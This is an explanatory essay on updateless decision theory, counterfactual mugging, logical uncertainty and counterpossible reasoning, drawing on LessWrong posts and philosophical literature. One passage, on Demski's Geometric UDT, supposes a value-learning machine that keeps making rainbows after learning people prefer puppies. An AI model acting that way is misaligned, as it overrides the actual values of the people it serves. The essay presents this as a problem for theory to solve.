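An updateless choice is only as good as the probabilities it starts from. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 LessWrong post, asks where the two 0.5s in the mugging calculation come from. For the coin, they come from Omega telling you it was fair. No coin toss settled Q, and your 1/2 for Q only reflects that you had no idea.

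This hardly matters for the test sheet. If you say "even", all the sheets are right when Q is even and none are when Q is odd. If you say "odd", 99% of them are right in both cases. If *r* is your credence that Q is even before the calculator shows anything, saying "even" gets an expected share *r* of the sheets right, and saying "odd" gets 0.99. Saying "odd" is therefore better unless you were already more than 99% sure that Q was even.

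How far back you go to choose a plan also matters less than you might think. Suppose you borrowed two other calculators before the test, both showed "even", and the copy's world shares that history. Your starting credence in "even" is then 0.9999, and you should tell Omega "even", because the copy would be wrong to trust one display over two. An updateless person can still use those two readings, because a plan made before borrowing the calculators could have covered the case where both showed "even", and it would have included the same instruction.

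*Doubts about Updatelessness* makes this point in general terms. In its example, you win $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided you would have paid $1 if it were 0. You may first look at another bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. Paying regardless is worth $0.50 on average, while paying only when the visible bit is 1 is worth $0.625, so you should look. This assumes that the visible bit has the same value in the world Omega imagines. The post concludes that you should update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's counterfactual before choosing a policy. In Nesov's problem, everything stays the same until the display lights up.

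The starting point has more influence when you don't know what kind of predictor you might meet. One reader of the mugging invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. If you have a probability *n* of meeting No-mega and otherwise meet Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *n*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *n*. Paying is better only if *n* is below about 33%. An updateless person can't simply rely on the fact that Omega is the one standing in front of them, because they have to judge the policy by how likely each predictor was beforehand.

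Outside simple examples, your starting probabilities may leave out things that matter. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) accepts that updateless reasoning is exactly what you need to get the best expected result as judged by a given set of starting probabilities. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of trapped priors, which are early beliefs that carry too much weight for later evidence to correct. According to a comment in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, you can allow for your own ignorance in advance only up to a point, because "eventually your prior needs to end", and this happens long before you know enough to commit yourself to something forever.

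The LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited May 2026) describes attempts at a compromise that let some of the starting probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence. *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) offers a concrete version, designed for a machine that has to learn what people value. Suppose we are equally likely to value rainbows, worth 100 if the machine makes them, or puppies, worth 90, and the machine will soon find out which. If we care only about our own world, the machine should find out and then make whichever one we value.

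Suppose that whichever of the two we turn out to want, we value it just as much when it is made in the world where we wanted the other. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making whatever we turn out to want has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that we love puppies.

Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The machine considers only policies that do at least as well under each hypothesis as updating normally would, then picks the one whose gains above that level have the largest product. This keeps the machine from completely ignoring any hypothesis, whatever the starting probabilities are.

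Demski developed this for uncertainty about values, and its answer to Nesov's question depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose the guaranteed level is what Nisan's answer, "even", would achieve. If "Q is even" and "Q is odd" are separate parties, switching to "odd" lowers the share of correct sheets from 1 to 0.99 for the first and raises it from 0 to 0.99 for the second. The first party's small loss blocks the switch, so you say "even". If you treat them as a single hypothesis that gives each a probability of 0.5, the switch raises the expected share from 0.50 to 0.99, so you say "odd".

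## When the disputed belief is a mathematical truth

Q is too complicated to evaluate, so you might be wrong about it. HonoreDB, the reader who first distinguished the two picking rules, applied the same reasoning to a sum everybody can do. You believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Omega draws a world at random and reports that your copy there believes that 2 + 2 = 3. HonoreDB concluded that your credence in 2 + 2 = 4 should fall to slightly less than one half.

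The calculation is the same as before, with your mind in place of the calculator. If you get simple sums wrong one time in a billion, your own belief favors 4 over 3 by about a billion to one. The copy's belief favors 3 by the same factor, so the two cancel.

This reasoning depends on four assumptions. Your conviction that 2 + 2 = 4 has to count as just one piece of fallible evidence, so you can't use it to mark the copy's answer wrong. You and the copy have to be interchangeable. People have to be as likely to believe 3 when the answer is 4 as to believe 4 when the answer is 3. And 3 and 4 have to have been equally probable before you did any thinking, because disagreeing with the copy only returns you to those initial probabilities.

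HonoreDB's "slightly less" makes sense if there are other possible answers. Suppose the answers 0 to 9 are equally likely beforehand, and a mind that errs is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones. You and your copy then have a small chance of both being wrong. With an error rate of 1%, your credence would be 0.498 each for 4 and 3, with the remaining 0.004 spread over the other eight answers.

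### Being unsure of a mathematical fact

The commenter MC_Escherichia objected to Nesov's original problem, arguing that Q has the same parity in every world, so it makes no sense to weigh worlds where Q is even against worlds where it is odd. Nesov replied that you have to reason about possibilities that may be impossible, because you don't yet know which ones are impossible.

This kind of ignorance is called *logical uncertainty*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it using a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of the output because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and you haven't worked that out. You can learn about the digit by thinking harder, but not about the coin.

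Standard probability theory does not allow doubt about the digit. It requires you to be at least as confident of B as of A whenever A implies B. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, so a perfect Bayesian would be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By that standard, you should have known whether Q was even or odd before you used the calculator. The starting credence of 1/2 therefore needs some other justification.

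Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer. They consider a market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is your credence in the sentence. A slow theorem-proving process publishes results over time. Your prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if, roughly, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount.

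This criterion leads to many sensible habits. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows, and the price of "the *n*th digit is even" should approach 50 cents.

The market also makes Nesov's reply precise. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market uses "propositionally consistent worlds", which assign true or false to sentences in a way that is consistent with logical connectives like "and" and "not" and with the theorems published so far. Until a theorem settles the parity of Q, the calculation includes both worlds where Q is even and worlds where Q is odd, even though one of these groups is mathematically impossible.

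This supports a starting credence of 1/2 for Q, since about half of similar formulas are even, but it helps HonoreDB much less. The claims most similar to "2 + 2 = 3" are sums whose answer is one too low, and none of those is true. The sum 2 + 2 = 4 also has a very short proof, and once the process has published it, 2 + 2 = 3 is false in every remaining world. Logical induction treats published theorems as correct, so it would need a fallible theorem-prover to represent HonoreDB's doubt. Even then, it might not give you a figure for one particular sum, since most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

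### How somebody could believe that 2 + 2 = 3

People in different worlds can have different beliefs about the same arithmetic, just as two calculators can show different answers for the same formula, so Omega's report doesn't require a world where 2 + 2 is 3.

In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that "unconditional facts are not the same as unconditional beliefs." He can't conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, but he can easily imagine one that would persuade him it was. In that situation, he puts two earplugs next to two others and sees three, although none has disappeared. He gets three again when he pictures the sum in his head and when he uses a pocket calculator. He would then suspect that a neurological fault had added one to all the sums in his memory.

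A mathematical truth is the best case for treating your belief as an instrument reading. You came to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 through processes that could have gone wrong. One reader objected that anybody who says two and two make three has stopped talking about the integers. If your copy uses the words differently, the two of you don't disagree, and the predictor's report gives you no evidence about arithmetic. But your copy could also mean what you mean and be mistaken.

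How much you should update depends heavily on why the copy is mistaken. Suppose its world split from yours this morning, and it has since had a small stroke that changed its memory for sums. Before the split, you and the copy shared decades of experience with counting, all of which favored 4. If your belief and the copy's cancelled out, you would return to the credence that experience gave you. The stroke isn't evidence against 4 either, because it would have changed the copy's memory in the same way whether 2 + 2 is 4 or 3, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

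Your confidence can fall to one half only if the copies learned arithmetic separately from you. HonoreDB's allowance for being deceived could work this way. Suppose that in one life out of a billion, somebody deceives you from birth so thoroughly that you mistake 3 for 4 or 4 for 3. If a randomly drawn copy disagrees with you, one of you has had such a life, and you can't tell which from memory.

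You would also need to be extraordinarily sure that the draw was random. Random draws produce such a disagreement only about twice in a billion times, so seeing one strongly suggests a search. If you had given the contrast rule one chance in a million, you should still be 99.9% sure that 2 + 2 = 4 after the report. If you had given it one chance in a billion, you should still be 67% sure. You should fall to 50% only if you were much surer of Omega's picking rule than of 2 + 2 = 4. That is hard to justify, because somebody told you the rule, and people misunderstand or misremember what they are told far more often than once in a billion times.

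### Using arithmetic to doubt arithmetic

A further problem with HonoreDB's argument is that the calculation that gives you one half involves multiplying and dividing, which are harder than adding 2 and 2. If you conclude that 2 + 2 might well be 3, you have little reason to trust the calculation that persuaded you. This doesn't happen with Q, because you doubt the calculator and work out what follows in your own head.

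To update on Omega's report, you need a likelihood ratio, which requires the probability of that report if 2 + 2 = 3. But if 2 + 2 = 3, subtracting 2 from both sides gives 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 more gives 1 = 0, so a probability of 1 would be the same as a probability of 0. Calculations that assume 2 + 2 = 3 are therefore unreliable, although you can still estimate how often somebody with a faulty memory would believe it.

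Nesov and Tyrrell McAllister disagreed about a more general version of this problem. Nesov had used a formula instead of a coin to compare *observational knowledge*, which you get by looking at a display, with *logical knowledge*, which you get by reasoning. McAllister couldn't see what logical knowledge remained once observational knowledge was set aside. To check that 2 + 2 is even, you might picture two pairs of dots or go through a formal proof line by line. Either way, you rely on your brain, which McAllister called an "imperfect wetware calculator".

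Nesov partly accepted this, but he said that you still need some particular procedure for thinking about your imperfections, and that logic belongs at the level where you just carry out that procedure. He wasn't sure how to combine the two views.

You can treat any one of your beliefs, including 2 + 2 = 4, as a reading that could be wrong, but you can't treat them all that way at once, because you need some of them to interpret the rest. If you suspect only that you have misremembered one sum, you can still use the calculation. You can also check the sum independently, for example by counting on your fingers, and a few such checks will soon make you confident again.

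If your doubt extends to counting, memory and every other way of checking, you can't reassure yourself like this. But then you can't rely on the calculation either, so it gives you no reason to settle on one half. Omega's report might still be a reason to worry about your mind, but it wouldn't determine how much you should worry.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that strong forms of self-trust are impossible in a formal proof setting, although human mathematicians trust their future reasoning fairly well. Logical inductors, the reasoners that meet their criterion, learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. Neither this kind of trust nor van Fraassen's reflection principle gives you a reason to defer to a copy who believes that 2 + 2 = 3.

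### What if Q had been odd?

Suppose that Q is even. The claim that your copy would have been right if Q had been odd is then a *counterpossible*, a statement about what would have followed from something impossible. On the standard theory, you evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the relevant possible worlds where its condition holds. No possible world has an odd Q, so no world can make the counterfactual false, and it counts as true whatever comes after the condition. Williamson defends this result in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. On his view, it is true that your copy would have been right if Q had been odd, and also true that your copy would have been wrong.

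Philosophers such as Daniel Nolan, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno think that some counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, are false. For example, Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems obvious that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. These philosophers add impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals to accommodate such judgments.

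Williamson replies that mathematicians need counterpossibles to explain their proofs. For example, if *p* were the largest prime, then one more than the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *p* would be prime, because no prime would divide it. It would also not be prime, because it is bigger than *p*. This contradiction shows that there is no largest prime. But the first step may be false if we judge it by an impossible world where *p* is the largest prime and the usual consequences don't follow.

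Williamson gives a simpler example that works like the subtraction above. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1. Brogaard and Salerno object that this doesn't show what is true in the *nearest* impossible world where 5 + 7 is 13. Williamson replies that the same objection would apply to the proof about primes, and mathematicians have never thought they needed to answer it.

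Williamson attributes the judgment about Hobbes to a useful but fallible habit. We imagine that the condition holds, decide whether the rest seems right, and give the whole conditional the same verdict. The dispute continues, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) cites work from both sides, including a 2018 response to Williamson by Berto, French, Priest and Ripley. Garrabrant and colleagues would like a good reasoner to give sensible answers to counterpossible questions, as mathematicians do when asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. They describe the case of their own algorithm as "interesting but unclear".

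You don't need to settle this to decide what to believe about Q. The likelihood ratio uses the probability of Omega's report if Q *is* odd, which is possible as far as you know, not what would have happened if Q *had been* odd. Williamson's thesis is mainly about objective possibility, not what is possible given what somebody knows. He does argue that you can't assign probabilities conditional on something that holds nowhere in your range of possibilities, because every claim and its negation would then have probability 1. But "Q is odd" holds in part of that range until you rule it out.

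### A proof against a calculator

Impossible worlds are harder to avoid when Omega acts on what you would have said if the mathematics had come out differently. Nesov raised this possibility with a variant of the test. You find the parity of Q by a method that goes wrong only once in a trillion, such as a very careful proof, and conclude that Q is even. Your copy has only a calculator that goes wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". Nesov thought you should still tell Omega to write the calculator's answer, "odd", on the copy's sheet.

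The calculator should hardly affect your own belief. Your chance of being wrong rises from one in a trillion to about nine in a trillion under the random rule, and stays the same under the contrast rule.

Nesov's answer comes from updateless reasoning. To apply it here, you need to know which version of you Omega consults when the calculator shows "odd". Omega might rerun your proof method and ask whichever version of you results, or it might only ask a version who proved that Q is even, whether or not it really is. The table gives the share of the copy's sheets that are correct.

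| Whom Omega consults | You ask for the answer you proved | You ask for the calculator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever results from running your proof method | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| Always somebody who "proved" the opposite of the display | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With the first Omega, you should ask for the answer you proved, because that corrects the calculator's mistakes. Nesov's answer is right for the second. If you are unsure which Omega you are dealing with, you should follow Nesov only if you think the probability that it is the second is greater than one in nine.

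When the calculator shows "odd", it is right nine times in ten. In all of those cases, though, the second Omega has to consult a version of you who "proved" that an odd number is even.

This is coherent if a "proof" is just an argument you took to be valid. You might have misread a symbol or forgotten a condition. Such mistakes are very rare, but Omega can search for a world where you made one. McAllister asked why the variant couldn't have used a coin and two scanners of different reliability, and on this reading it could have. Nesov wanted to show that knowledge certified by a proof doesn't help you choose. That is true with the second Omega, which will find somebody with a faulty proof however rare such people are, but not with the first.

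It is much less clear what Omega would be doing if it had to consult a version of you who gave a *valid* proof that an odd number is even. Running your method correctly would never produce such a person, so Omega would have to change the results of some of your reasoning itself.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* examines this problem using a version of the counterfactual mugging in which a distant digit of π replaces the coin. Many different calculations would produce the digit. Some use methods nobody has invented yet, some are encrypted, and some check themselves and report an error if anybody interferes. To make them all give a false answer, Omega would have to change everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

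Omega could instead change only the calculations it recognizes, but then the outcome depends on how you calculate. Suppose the digit is really 1, and Omega rewards anyone who would have paid if it had been 0. Two agents know the digit, and both would pay only if they could tell the situation wasn't real. Omega simulates each with the digit changed to 0. One agent calculates the digit in a way Omega overlooks, so it still gets 1, realizes the situation isn't real, and pays. The other's calculation now gives 0, so it believes the situation is real and refuses. Only the first gets the reward, although both behave identically in the real world.

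The post calls this an unfair problem and compares Omega's changes to tampering with an agent's prior. It concludes that such puzzles have more to do with controlling the computation the predictor runs than with caring about impossible worlds. The same applies to Nesov's variant. If Omega changes only what you think you have proved, you can still choose the instruction the altered version of you will give. If Omega also changes how you reason about instructions, your decision to ask for the calculator's answer may have no effect on what Omega writes.
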